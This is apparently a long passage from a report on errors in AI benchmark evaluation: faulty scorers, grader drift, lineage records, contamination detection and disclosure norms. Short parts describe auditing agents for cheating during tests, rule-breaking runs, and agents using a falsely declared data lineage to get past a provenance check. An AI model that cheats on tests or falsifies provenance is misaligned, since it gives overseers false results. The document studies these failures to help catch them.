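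Li and colleagues introduced another fault while fixing an earlier one, in which edits had not reached the scorer. Their new ToxiGen scorer compared the probabilities of two possible next tokens, one for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic". It requested only the 50 most likely tokens, and on most items neither was among them, so the scorer treated both as impossible and chose the more common label.

Format and wording edits could not change that default answer, so their measured effect was exactly zero. Content edits had an apparent effect of 0.2 only because they changed the correct label. The formula gives a ratio of 0.2/0.01, or 20, compared with 8.2 for Qwen and 11.2 for Mistral after the repair. The fault raised the ratio and made the benchmark look perfectly stable. Li and colleagues found the fault by inspecting the stored probabilities.

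The repaired results include another suspicious value. On TruthfulQA, the average change from content edits is 1.000 for both models, so every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right under all three edits. Models rarely behave so regularly, but a program would produce this result if it reversed the answer key while the model's choice stayed the same. Li and colleagues warn that a large change could come from a scoring fault they had not caught.

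### Errors in the final calculation

Li and colleagues compared each edited item with its original, so the scores came in pairs. They estimated the margin of error with a bootstrap, which draws items at random many times and recalculates the result. Their older code drew the original and edited scores separately, which broke up the pairs. For a difference between two scores *A* and *B*,

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

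Drawing the before and after scores separately drops the covariance term from the variance of their difference. A difficult item usually stays difficult after a small edit, so the covariance is positive and dropping it makes the interval too wide. Suppose a model scores 50% on 200 items both before and after an edit, and its results change on 10% of the items. The correct standard error of the difference is 2.2 percentage points, but separate draws give 5.0.

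Li and colleagues give the example of a Llama model on ToxiGen, with a ratio of about 9.5 and an interval 26.4 wide. The fault in the code distorted the margin of error and probably made the result look less certain than it was. They dropped Llama before repairing the code, so they have no correct interval for comparison.

The remaining fault was in the interpretation of the ratio. On TruthfulQA, a content edit should change the correct answer. On BBQ, it swaps one demographic group for another, and a fair model should answer as before. A low ratio is therefore a bad sign on TruthfulQA but can be a good one on BBQ. Qwen's ratio on BBQ was zero, but its accuracy on the three-option questions was 34%, close to guessing. The model may have been fair, or it may have picked the same option every time. The ratio was accurate, but it gave a misleading picture of the benchmark.

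The last step of a calculation can also overstate a dangerous capability, as METR (2026) found in its time horizon estimates. METR models the chance that an AI system completes a task as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Until March 3, 2026, the program that fitted this curve mistakenly penalised high values of β, which made the curves too flat. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes takes longer to fall to 50%.

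Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The penalty tended to lower the estimates for weak models, so it also made progress look faster. The correction is small compared with the margin of error, which often spans a factor of two in each direction.

### Limits of the self-audit

Li and colleagues present their work as a single case study. They registered their analysis plan before they found the TruthfulQA ordering fault and the ToxiGen fault, so they call everything after those discoveries exploratory. Their five types of fault cover only those that they found in their own code and that were invisible in the results, so the list is incomplete and does not show how common such faults are elsewhere.

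Some of the repaired results are also uncertain. Li and colleagues did not check the ToxiGen and XSTest scorers against human judgement, and they left several known problems unfixed. None of the ten model-benchmark combinations could pass their full six-point gate, because two of its checks were not yet in place. They draw no conclusion about whether any of the five benchmarks is valid.

The repairs changed the verdict for seven of the ten combinations in this project. Berriche and colleagues provide broader evidence that processing faults are common. They found at least two types of fault in each of eight benchmarks, for a total of 34 combinations of benchmark and fault type. But they chose cybersecurity partly because its faults are unusually easy to see, so their count may not carry over to other fields.

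### Toxicity scores that changed with the Perspective API

A grader can change even if the evaluators don't change their own code. The Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 prompts, used the API to score both the prompts and models' responses to them.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with Perspective API in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 in the 2020 release to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Jigsaw had retrained the model behind the API, and users could not request the older version.

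The change also affected rankings. HELM, a suite that adds new models over time, had published toxicity results for 37 models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved texts in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking, though the least toxic models hardly moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic, when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

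The newer version usually gave lower scores, so models that HELM had tested earlier looked too toxic compared with recent ones. Comparing a new safety method with older published scores could create the same false impression of progress. UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, had a published score of 33.2% for expected maximum toxicity, which is based on the worst of 25 responses to each prompt. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts only a few months after publication and got 23.6%. They found no announcement that explained the difference.

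Rescoring only the models' responses caused another error. Evaluators report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and about 10,000 prompts that the new version scored as non-toxic stayed in the toxic group because of their old labels. Keeping those labels made models look less toxic than rescoring both prompts and responses did.

HELM's own calculation could also make a model look safer than it was. It took five responses to each prompt, but if all five were identical and toxic, it counted one toxic response and still divided by five, giving a toxicity rate of 20% instead of 100%.

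According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and users will get no help moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so researchers can still compare other tools with it.

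### Updates to judge models

Judge models change too, and a newer version is not consistently stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of several models as essay graders. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose by 0.025 to 0.059 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 from 4.5 to 4.6.

An update can also make a judge model nearly useless for ranking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 as the judge changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score.

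The software used to contact a judge model can affect the judge's labels. During work on the bias test *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge began to label answers differently from one day to the next, which the researchers confirmed by rescoring 150 saved answers. The likely cause was that the software used to contact the judge had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens of its own text before each prompt.

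Similar changes affect developers' own safety results. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

### Why the final score is not enough

Suppose evaluators save only a score of 44% on 200 questions. The parser may have read all 200 answers and found 88 correct, or it may have read only 88 answers, all of them correct, with the other 112 counted as wrong. Nobody can later tell from the score which of these happened.

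The saved replies would reveal the parsing fault, but finding the edits that never reached the scorer requires the exact prompts the model received. The ToxiGen fault appeared only in the probabilities for individual items. Correcting the margin of error requires each item's score before and after the edit.

Berriche and colleagues distinguish between rescoring saved outputs and generating new ones. Rescoring keeps the model's answers fixed, so any difference in the result comes from the change in scoring. Running the model again produces new answers, so a different score could also come from chance or from a change in the model. A commercial model may have changed or gone offline since the first run.

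Pozzobon and colleagues could measure the effect of the Perspective updates only because other researchers had published their models' responses. After the service closes, checking an old result will also require the original score for each response, because the responses alone will not show which ones Perspective had rated toxic.

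## Lineage records and audits that catch these errors

Evaluators can rescore an old result from saved responses, but they need a lineage record to see where the test items came from and who labelled them. Records can be incomplete or wrong, so evaluators also need to check the data itself for copies, leaks and borrowed labels.

### A minimal lineage record

A lineage record links each scored response to everything that produced it. For one item in a hypothetical benchmark, it could contain these fields:

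| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Item identifier | B-212 |
| Parent item | A-043 |
| Source and date | Version 1.2 of a public archive, downloaded 3 March 2026 |
| Content hash | Hash of the exact text that the harness sent |
| Transformations | Rewording by a named language model on 5 March; reformatting by version 7 of a cleaning script on 9 March |
| Labels | "Fraud", from annotator 3, who saw no draft label; "refused", from the judge model |
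| Versions | Tested model, harness, judge model and judge prompt |

A content hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text. Changing even one character gives a completely different hash, so matching hashes mean two texts are almost certainly identical. Comparing hashes of the final prompts would have exposed the edits that never reached Li and colleagues' scorer, because the original and "edited" prompts would have had the same hash.

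A record of each prompt's parent item shows which prompts belong together, even if rewording or translation has left them with no words in common. Without it, analysts have to guess the groups from similarities in the text.

The version fields are harder to fill in. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) logged both the model name requested and the name the service returned, and noted when the two differed. But no provider offered a permanently fixed version, so even a careful entry may not identify a commercial model exactly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends saving the grader's input, rubric and decision with the submission it graded.

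### W3C PROV and the Croissant format

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model for lineage records called *PROV-DM*. It defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or another thing.

An entity is anything with a history, such as a dataset, a prompt or a score. An activity is a process that uses entities and generates new ones, such as translating a prompt or grading a response. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. The record shows which entities each activity used and generated, which entities derive from others, and which agent was responsible. An edited file counts as a new entity, so the earlier version keeps its own history.

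*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The provenance record leads from the article to the chart, then to figures grouped by region, and finally to a government dataset and a list of regions. It also names the employee who grouped the figures and drew the chart. The blogger can compare the data at each step to find where the error entered.

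MLCommons, an industry consortium, now recommends PROV in Croissant, its machine-readable format for describing datasets. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) shows how to record the origin of a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. In one example, every image label carries the identifier of the person who made it, which an auditor needs to check whether the labels are independent. The format can also store a hash for each file and mark which records are for training and which for testing.

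All of this is optional. The required fields include the dataset's name, licence, creator and publication date, so a dataset with no recorded origin still conforms. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, but not how many record provenance. Hosting sites can generate a Croissant file from existing documentation, but this can't recover a parent dataset that nobody documented. A generated file could also repeat a mistake, such as the default "train" label that led the Soofi S team to train on GPQA.

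Even the specification's opening example is faulty. The values in its SHA-256 fields have 32 characters instead of 64, so a program that checked the downloaded files against them would report an error.

### Tracing an error through a lineage graph

A hypothetical safety evaluation has five steps:

1. An evaluator downloads 100 harmful requests from a public archive.
2. A language model rewords each request four times, which gives 500 prompts including the originals.
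3. A script cleans up the formatting and writes the prompts to a new file.
4. The harness sends the cleaned prompts to a model and saves the responses.
5. A judge model labels the responses, and a scoring script reports an attack success rate of 3%, or 15 out of 500.

In PROV's terms, the five steps are activities. The files, responses, labels and final rate are entities, and the evaluator, models and scripts are agents.

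Someone reading the responses notices that many "refusals" are complaints about an unfinished request. The record links each of these responses to a prompt in the cleaned file and then to its parent in the file from step 2. The parent prompts are complete but the cleaned ones are cut off, so step 3 must have caused the error. The record lists the script and version used in that step, and the evaluator finds that the script deleted everything after a semicolon in 200 prompts.

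The evaluator then follows the graph forward from the cleaned file to find every result that depends on it, including tests of other models. If all 15 harmful responses came from the 300 intact prompts, the rate on those prompts is 5%. Repairing and rerunning the 200 damaged prompts would give a better correction, since they may differ from the intact ones. The graph also shows that the 500 prompts were derived from only 100 originals, five from each, so the margin of error must account for this grouping.

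### Exact copies and shared runs of words

Comparing hashes is the least demanding way to look for copied test items. The auditor standardises every text, for example by converting it to lower case and removing extra spaces, then hashes it and looks for hashes that occur in both the test and training data. This finds identical copies quickly but misses any copy with even one changed word.

Exact matches can also occur without leakage. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) compared a code retrieval benchmark with a training set from different sources. In one part of the benchmark, 46 questions had an exact match in the training set. All were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array", and none of the code in that part had an exact match.

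A search for n-gram overlap can find partial copies. The script that natolambert published with the RewardBench matches is a simple example:

1. Take all the RewardBench prompts and the prompts from one of six parts of Skywork's data.
2. Convert them to lower case, ignore punctuation and one-letter words, and list every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words.
3. For each pair of prompts, calculate an overlap score from the runs they share.
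4. Flag the Skywork prompt if the score is above zero.
5. For each RewardBench prompt, save the Skywork prompt with the highest score so that a person can inspect it.
6. Repeat for the other five parts, then delete all flagged Skywork examples.

Any shared run of 8 to 13 words contains a shared run of 7, so checking for the longer runs doesn't change which prompts the script flags. It only raises the scores of longer matches, which puts the most likely copies at the top of the list.

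Shorter runs catch more edited copies but produce more false matches. Lambert's search misses a copy if every seventh word is changed. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* first used runs of only four characters, but had to replace that rule because it removed 92–96% of the candidate training rows. *IronLLM* (2026) reduces false matches by giving rare phrases more weight than common ones and by considering overlap in the question and answer together.

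These choices make published overlap rates hard to compare. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that well-known analyses of GPT-3's training data and of C4, a web dataset, used different run lengths and standardised the text differently.

The formula for similarity matters too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Jaccard similarity, the number of runs that two texts share divided by the number of different runs in both texts together:

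$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a question with 150 different runs appears in full in a document with 3,000, the Jaccard similarity is only 5%. Containment, which divides the number of shared runs by the number in the question, is 100%. It is the better measure when a short test item could be inside a long document.

A low overlap rate can also mislead if it counts training documents instead of test items. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a search of all the training data for a set of language models, using runs of eight tokens. The highest rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. In a collection of a million documents, that would be 260, enough to contain every question in a small benchmark. The developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 they reported results on, so anyone who tests the models on the others would have to check for overlap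 separately.

### Copies in different words

To find reworded test items, auditors can compare embeddings. They calculate an embedding for every test item and training text, then measure the angle between each pair:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *u* and *v* are the two embeddings, and a value near 1 means the texts are probably close in meaning. A person or judge model then checks the closest pairs to rule out those whose questions only share a topic.

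*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* used this method to find reworded items in Olmo 3's training data, then tested whether other developers' published filters would have removed them. The best single filter for CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, came from OpenAI's work on GPT-4 and looks for shared strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.27% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.57%.

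This was a hard test for the filters because Olmo's developers had already filtered their data, which probably removed many of the easier matches. The definition of a duplicate was also broad enough to include training items that pose a more general problem than the test item, and some developers would consider those items legitimate training material. Even so, the results show that finding no n-gram matches is very weak evidence that a dataset contains no reworded copies.

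The embedding search also makes errors. The judge model identified at least 96% of the pairs that people considered equivalent, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which one problem was part of the other. It also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates, which can produce many false alarms when true duplicates are rare. If 1% of 10,000 candidate pairs are duplicates, a judge that finds all 100 but wrongly accepts 5.5% of the rest will flag about 645 pairs, 84% of them false alarms. The researchers therefore had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs.

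### Splits grouped by origin

Developers who split one dataset into training and test sets can prevent many leaks by keeping related items in the same set. *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed* describes this approach for SecureCode, a dataset for teaching models to write secure code. Its developers compared the first user message in each example, grouped those with a Jaccard similarity above 0.75, and put each group entirely in one set. The share of contaminated test examples fell from 11.6% to zero. That measurement relies on the same threshold, so less similar rewordings may remain.

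Developers can also hold out whole sources, as Fomin did in the leave-one-dataset-out tests. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) measured how much this matters compared with other leaks. bioLeak is a package for the statistical language R that builds grouped splits and audits the resulting models. Korkmaz used it to predict three-year survival from the activity of 2,000 genes in 2,015 samples from 14 ovarian cancer studies.

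The experiment changed one thing at a time. The last model also received three inputs that Korkmaz had planted to leak information: the average outcome in each patient's study, the patient's own outcome with random noise added, and a summary of gene activity calculated from the training and test data together.

| Genes available to the model | Split | Planted inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, selected from the training data | Whole studies held out | No | 0.610 |
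| All 2,000 | Whole studies held out | No | 0.682 |
| All 2,000 | Random | No | 0.717 |
| All 2,000 | Random | Yes | 0.810 |

The planted inputs account for 47% of the total gap of 0.200, the change in gene selection for 36%, and the random split for 17%. Korkmaz points out that these shares depend on the order of the changes.

But the 36% is a real gain rather than inflation, because giving the model all 2,000 genes improved its performance in the same strict test. Without that step, the gap is 0.128, of which the planted inputs explain 73% and the random split 27%. Korkmaz also chose the strength of the planted inputs, so neither set of percentages shows which leaks matter most in practice.

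The experiment is more informative about audit tests. One test flags any single input that predicts the outcome too well. It missed the noisy copy of the outcome, which scored 0.54, below the threshold of 0.9. A test that considered all the inputs together distinguished the leaking model from the clean one (p = 0.01 versus 0.27). Comparing the models' predictions with shuffled outcomes gave p = 0.002 for all four models, which showed that each could predict something but not which one used leaked data.

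Holding out whole studies may still leave copies of test samples in the training data. In the strict test, Korkmaz found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples split between training and testing. Korkmaz suggests that they are repeat measurements or samples from the same patients, but the average sample would then have about 21 near-copies. That seems too many, so most pairs may be similar tumours. Korkmaz also writes that the duplicates do not inflate the strict test's score, but any true copies among them could, because each pair has one sample in training and the other in testing.

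### Canary strings and the order of test items

Auditors who have access to a model but not to its training data can test for benchmark contamination with a canary string, a unique random marker that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can search for the string and exclude any document that contains it. If some copies get through, the model may be able to complete the string from its first few characters. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model is very unlikely to complete it by chance.

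If a model can complete the marker string, it trained on some document containing that string, though the document may not have included the test items. Failure to complete the string is very weak evidence that the model didn't train on the items, because it may have seen the string too few times to memorise it, or someone may have copied the questions without it. Any marker would probably be missing from the reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S and from prompts that Llama reproduced from memory.

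Another test uses the order of the items in the published file. If a model has never seen the file, it has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. The auditor calculates the probability that the model assigns to the items in their published order, then repeats this for *K* random orders. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random orders at least as probable as the published one}}{K + 1}$$

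If the model assigns the published order of the items a higher probability than each of 99 random orders, the test gives p = 0.01. *Excess Separability* describes this test as the most statistically careful of those that need no training data. It works only if the published order was arbitrary, and it cannot detect items that the model saw reworded, in another file format or one at a time. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities for long texts, which many commercial services do not provide.

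### Checking whether labels are independent

To check labels, an auditor starts with the record of who made each one and what they had seen beforehand. The auditor looks for labels made by the same person in two supposedly separate files, and for raters who worked from a model's draft. Identical written comments or typos are strong evidence of copying, but identical yes-or-no labels are not, because two careful raters should often agree.

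If the record is incomplete, the auditor can have another person relabel a random sample without seeing the earlier labels. The sample must include items the original raters agreed on, which the TREC recheck left out. If the original raters had a kappa of 0.76 with each other but each has a kappa of about 0.6 with the new rater, copying could explain the difference, but so could a new rater who is less careful or interprets the instructions differently.

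To measure anchoring, evaluators can plant errors in the draft labels. For example, raters might leave 30% of the planted errors in place but make the same mistakes on only 5% of similar items when labeling from scratch. If *c* is the share of labels they copy, then 0.30 = *c* + 0.05(1 − *c*), so *c* is about 26%. None of these checks can detect mistakes that raters share because of ambiguous instructions, or that judge models share because of similar training.

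### Transcript review with CAISI's tool

Reading transcripts is the main way to find answers that leaked during a test. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it built a tool on Inspect, the open-source software that runs its evaluations. CAISI describes how it works:

1. Evaluators write a rubric for each benchmark. It lists known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and does not count, and includes an "other" category.
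2. The software combines the rubric with the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution.
3. Three reviewer models each report any cheating they find, with a confidence rating, a justification and the relevant message numbers.
4. The software combines their ratings into one score for the transcript.

CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could then discard the false alarms and improve the rubric. On hacking challenges, the reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts until CAISI gave them the official write-ups. Clearer rules in the tested model's instructions also reduced false alarms. Disagreements between reviewers pointed to unclear rules in the rubric.

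Keyword searches need fewer resources but are less reliable. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched hacking transcripts for the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. The search found a few, but people who read the transcripts found clear refusals that contained none of the obvious words. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts before building an automated search, especially successes that are unusually short and runs from models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones.

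The choice of reviewer model also matters. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models' stated reasoning, reports trials of three reviewers. DeepSeek V4 Flash often produced output that the tool's software could not read, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had little success, so Claude Opus 4.6 was chosen. A report that no cheating was found may therefore reflect the reviewer's limitations more than the tested model's behavior.

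Transcript review cannot show that a model remembered an answer from training unless the model mentions it. It can also miss answers that the harness supplied, as in the TAU-bench case, unless the reviewer has a copy of the test items.

### When the recorded lineage is false

An audit that relies on a lineage record can be wrong if the record is wrong. Bao and colleagues tested this with AI agents that build models to predict hospital deaths. The models may use only information available at a set time, such as admission. Length of stay is not known at admission, although using it would help a model score well on past cases.

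Their check gives each column of data a value *A* of 1 if it is available in time and 0 if it is not. An input built from several columns gets the lowest of their values:

$$A_{\text{derived}} = \min_j A_{\text{source},j}$$

A "risk score" that includes length of stay therefore fails the provenance check, whatever its name. A filter based on suspicious column names caught the leak in all ten test runs, but in none after Bao and colleagues renamed the columns. The provenance check caught it in all ten runs both before and after the renaming, and also rejected inputs with no recorded source in all ten runs.

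The provenance check accepted the leaking input when the record falsely listed only valid columns as its source. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the check relies on the declared lineage, and that detecting a false declaration requires tracking the data itself. For a test item, an auditor could rerun the recorded transformation on the recorded parent and compare the output's hash with the item's. This works for a cleaning script but not for a language model that may reword the same prompt differently each time.

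Real datasets can have false records too. SecureCode's developers had stated that every example was tied to a documented security incident. *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed* reports that they later checked 1,379 references in the web security part and removed 802 vulnerability identifiers that did not belong to their examples. In the AI security part, 613 of 747 examples presented made-up scenarios as real incidents, with invented statistics. Checking only whether each example named an incident would have missed these errors.

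### What audits cost and what outsiders can check

Keeping a lineage record while building a dataset takes much less work than reconstructing one later. SecureCode had to check every reference, even with AI agents helping, and then retrain its models on the corrected data.

Hashes and n-gram searches take little compute compared with training a model. Embeddings take more compute than hashes or n-gram searches. The Olmo 3 search covered about 260 gigabytes of text and took about two days on eight high-end GPUs, but it included only 1% of the pretraining data. Tests that retrain a model many times can take the most compute. Korkmaz estimates that retraining for every shuffle in a set of 9,000 simulations would have increased the running time from 75 minutes to more than 100 hours.

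Sampling transcripts saves money but can miss rare leaks. If leaked answers account for 0.3% of runs, the minimum NIST lists for Cybench, a random sample of 100 transcripts has only a 26% chance of including at least one.

The tests complement one another because each has different blind spots and needs different access:

| Test | What it can find | What it misses or wrongly flags | What the auditor needs |
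|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes | Identical copies and altered files | Misses any rewording; flags short, generic questions | Test and training texts, or their hashes |
| N-gram overlap | Partial copies | Misses paraphrases and translations; flags common phrases | Test and training texts |
| Embedding similarity | Reworded copies | Misses pairs below the cut-off; flags different questions on one topic | Test and training texts, and a judge |
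| Splits grouped by origin | Scores that depend on familiar sources | Misses the same data under another name | The origin of each item, and the ability to retrain |
| Canary string | Training on documents that contain the marker | Misses copies without the marker | Access to the model |
| Order of test items | Training on the published file | Misses reworded, reordered or scattered items | The model's probabilities |
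| Label checks | Copied or anchored labels | Misses errors that separate raters share | The author of each label, and new labels |
| Transcript review | Answers obtained during the test | Misses answers remembered from training; flags legitimate solutions | Transcripts and intended solutions |

An outsider without the training data can check a public benchmark for duplicates, relabel a sample and look for signs of memorisation. If evaluators publish their transcripts, outsiders can also look for leaks that occurred during the test. CAISI notes that the SWE-bench project publishes logs for entries on its leaderboard. When people learned that agents could see later versions of the code, they could use these logs to check how this had affected earlier results.

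If a model's training data is secret, no outside test can prove that the data excluded a test item. The developer can search the data and publish the result, but readers have to trust the developer's account, much as the LeakBench check relies on a declared source.

Open training data lets other people check a developer's account of that data. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data for test items, but outside researchers searched it and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the developers had reported results. The developers have since fixed the error.

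## What an evaluation report should disclose

Evaluators who keep a lineage record already have most of what readers need to judge a score. Each entry in this list helps readers detect a particular kind of error:

| What to disclose | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Source, date and version of each group of test items, and who or what wrote them | Items borrowed from another benchmark, which make two results look independent |
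| Versions of the tested model, harness and judge model | Scores that moved because the software or grader changed |
| Number of near-duplicates, with the similarity measure and threshold | Repeated requests that dominate the score |
| Effective sample size, and how the evaluators calculated the margin of error | A margin of error that treats related items as independent |
| Who or what made the labels, what they saw first, and how well independent labels agree | Copied or anchored labels, and judge models with shared errors |
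| Overlap searches: which training data, method and threshold, and how many matches | Test items or reference answers in the training data |
| Tools, internet access and the rules in the prompt | Answers that the model could look up |
| Transcript review: how many transcripts, who or what read them, and what they found | Answers that the model obtained during the test |
| Exclusions: items sent, replies received, replies read and items dropped, with reasons | Lost or unreadable replies that change the denominator |
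| The score with and without suspect items | A result that depends on those items |

Every entry needs a number or a plain statement that nobody checked. A developer could truthfully write "We removed test data from training" after deleting only exact copies, or after also searching for paraphrases and translations.

Evaluators should also report how many answers they scored and account for the rest. Readers would have seen that Gemma-4's score of 100% on the vulnerability test was unreliable if the report had disclosed that the scoring script read only two of the 1,000 answers. If evaluators flag runs for rule-breaking, they should state how they counted those runs in the results, since that choice alone moved METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

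### A disclosure for an invented refusal test

A disclosure can be short. This one is for an imaginary developer's test of its own Model X:

> Model X answered 24 of 400 harmful requests and refused 376, an attack success rate of 6.0% (95% interval 3.4% to 8.6%). We used test version 1.1, harness version 2.3 and Model X as released on 3 November 2026, with no tools, internet access or system prompt. Hashes confirm that the harness sent all 400 requests as approved. Six requests timed out, and we sent each of them once more. We excluded none. Staff wrote 240 of the requests in May 2026, a language model generated 60 (name and prompt in the appendix), and 100 came from version 1.0 of a public benchmark. Of the 400, 250 have no near-duplicate, and the other 150 are 50 requests in three wordings each. We searched for near-duplicates with an embedding similarity threshold of 0.85, and a person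 confirmed each match. The effective sample size is 312. Two people read every response in full, found none incomplete, and labelled all 400 without seeing each other's labels or a model's. They agreed on 390 (Cohen's kappa 0.78), and a third person decided the other 10. We searched all the fine-tuning data with the same threshold and matched 40 requests, all from the public benchmark. Without those 40, the attack success rate is 24 out of 360, or 6.7%. We did not search the pretraining data.

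The model answered 21 of the 250 requests that have no near-duplicate. Another 50 requests each appear in three wordings, and the model answered every wording of one and refused every wording of the other 49. Miller's correction for related items raises the standard error from 1.187 to 1.344 percentage points. Squaring the ratio of these errors gives a design effect of 1.28, so the 400 requests provide about as much precision as 312 independent ones.

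The same responses support four different rates. The 40 matched requests are 20 distinct ones, and the model refused them all.

| | All requests | Without the matched requests |
|---|---|---|
| Every wording counted | 24 of 400, or 6.0% | 24 of 360, or 6.7% |
| Each request counted once | 22 of 300, or 7.3% | 22 of 280, or 7.9% |

All four figures lie within the interval around the first, so the choice of counting rule makes little difference to a reader who wants a rough idea of the model's safety. But a developer whose release limit was 7% would care a great deal, and should choose the rule before seeing the results. The second column is not a corrected score, because the model might have refused the matched requests even if it had never trained on them.

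### Three proposals for fuller disclosure

CAISI advises evaluators to publish their transcripts so that outsiders can look for leaks and check that different evaluators used the same conditions. Evaluators who want to keep part of a test secret can publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. If they can't publish any, for commercial reasons or because the benchmark is private, they can describe the configuration and how reviewers searched the transcripts for cheating. This description is also useful when evaluators publish a subset, because a subset can miss rare leaks. CAISI also asks benchmark makers to specify whether models should have internet access and which rules the prompt should contain.

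*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a stricter norm for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score wherever it appears. It would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a score for that part.

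Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the results of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks.

Li and colleagues designed their six-point gate for audits that edit test items and measure how the scores change. They treat a result as confirmed only if it meets every condition:

1. Fewer than 20% of the edited prompts reach the scorer unchanged, and any pattern-matching rule can read at least 95% of the answers.
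2. The score on the unedited items beats a trivial strategy, such as guessing, by at least two standard errors.
3. Format or wording edits change scores by at least 0.02 on average, so that the ratio does not divide by almost nothing.
4. The bootstrap keeps each item's original and edited scores together.
5. The auditor states whether a content edit should change the model's answer or leave it alone.
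6. After every repair to the scoring code, someone inspects the new output and adds a test that fails on the old fault.

Li and colleagues report that, of their ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed a numerical check and two remained exploratory. They publish these verdicts separately because each requires a different response. For example, an unvalidated scorer needs human labels, while a failed numerical check may need a larger sample. Qwen's result on BBQ failed the numerical check because its score of 34.0% was only 0.7 points above guessing, and the check required about 6.7 points.

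Some of the thresholds are lenient. An audit could pass with 19% of its edits having no effect, and the 0.02 minimum is small compared with sampling error, since two standard errors are about 0.07 for a score of 50% on 200 items. The conditions on parsing, guessing and repairs would still suit almost any evaluation.

Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish a history of their own faults. Each entry would have eight fields:

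- an identifier and the type of fault
- the date, and how someone found it
- the results it affected
- how it looked in the reported numbers
- whether an earlier repair had introduced it
- the fix, with a test for it
- the change in each headline figure
- whether the fault is fixed, disclosed but unfixed, or out of scope

They consider an entry useless for auditing if it omits how the error looked to readers or how much the figure changed. Someone who sees only "fixed a parsing bug" cannot tell whether the earlier result was wrong by 0.1 points or by 50.

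None of the three proposals calls for disclosing duplicate counts or what raters saw before they labelled. An evaluator could follow all of them and still report a rate on AdvBench as if its 520 prompts were 520 separate requests.

### Binding law and voluntary guidance

These proposals are not legally binding, unlike Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Li and colleagues contrast Article 55 with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, and with GB/T 45654, a Chinese national standard. The framework and the standard call for the same kind of documented evidence as the Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can use it to help show that they comply with the Act.

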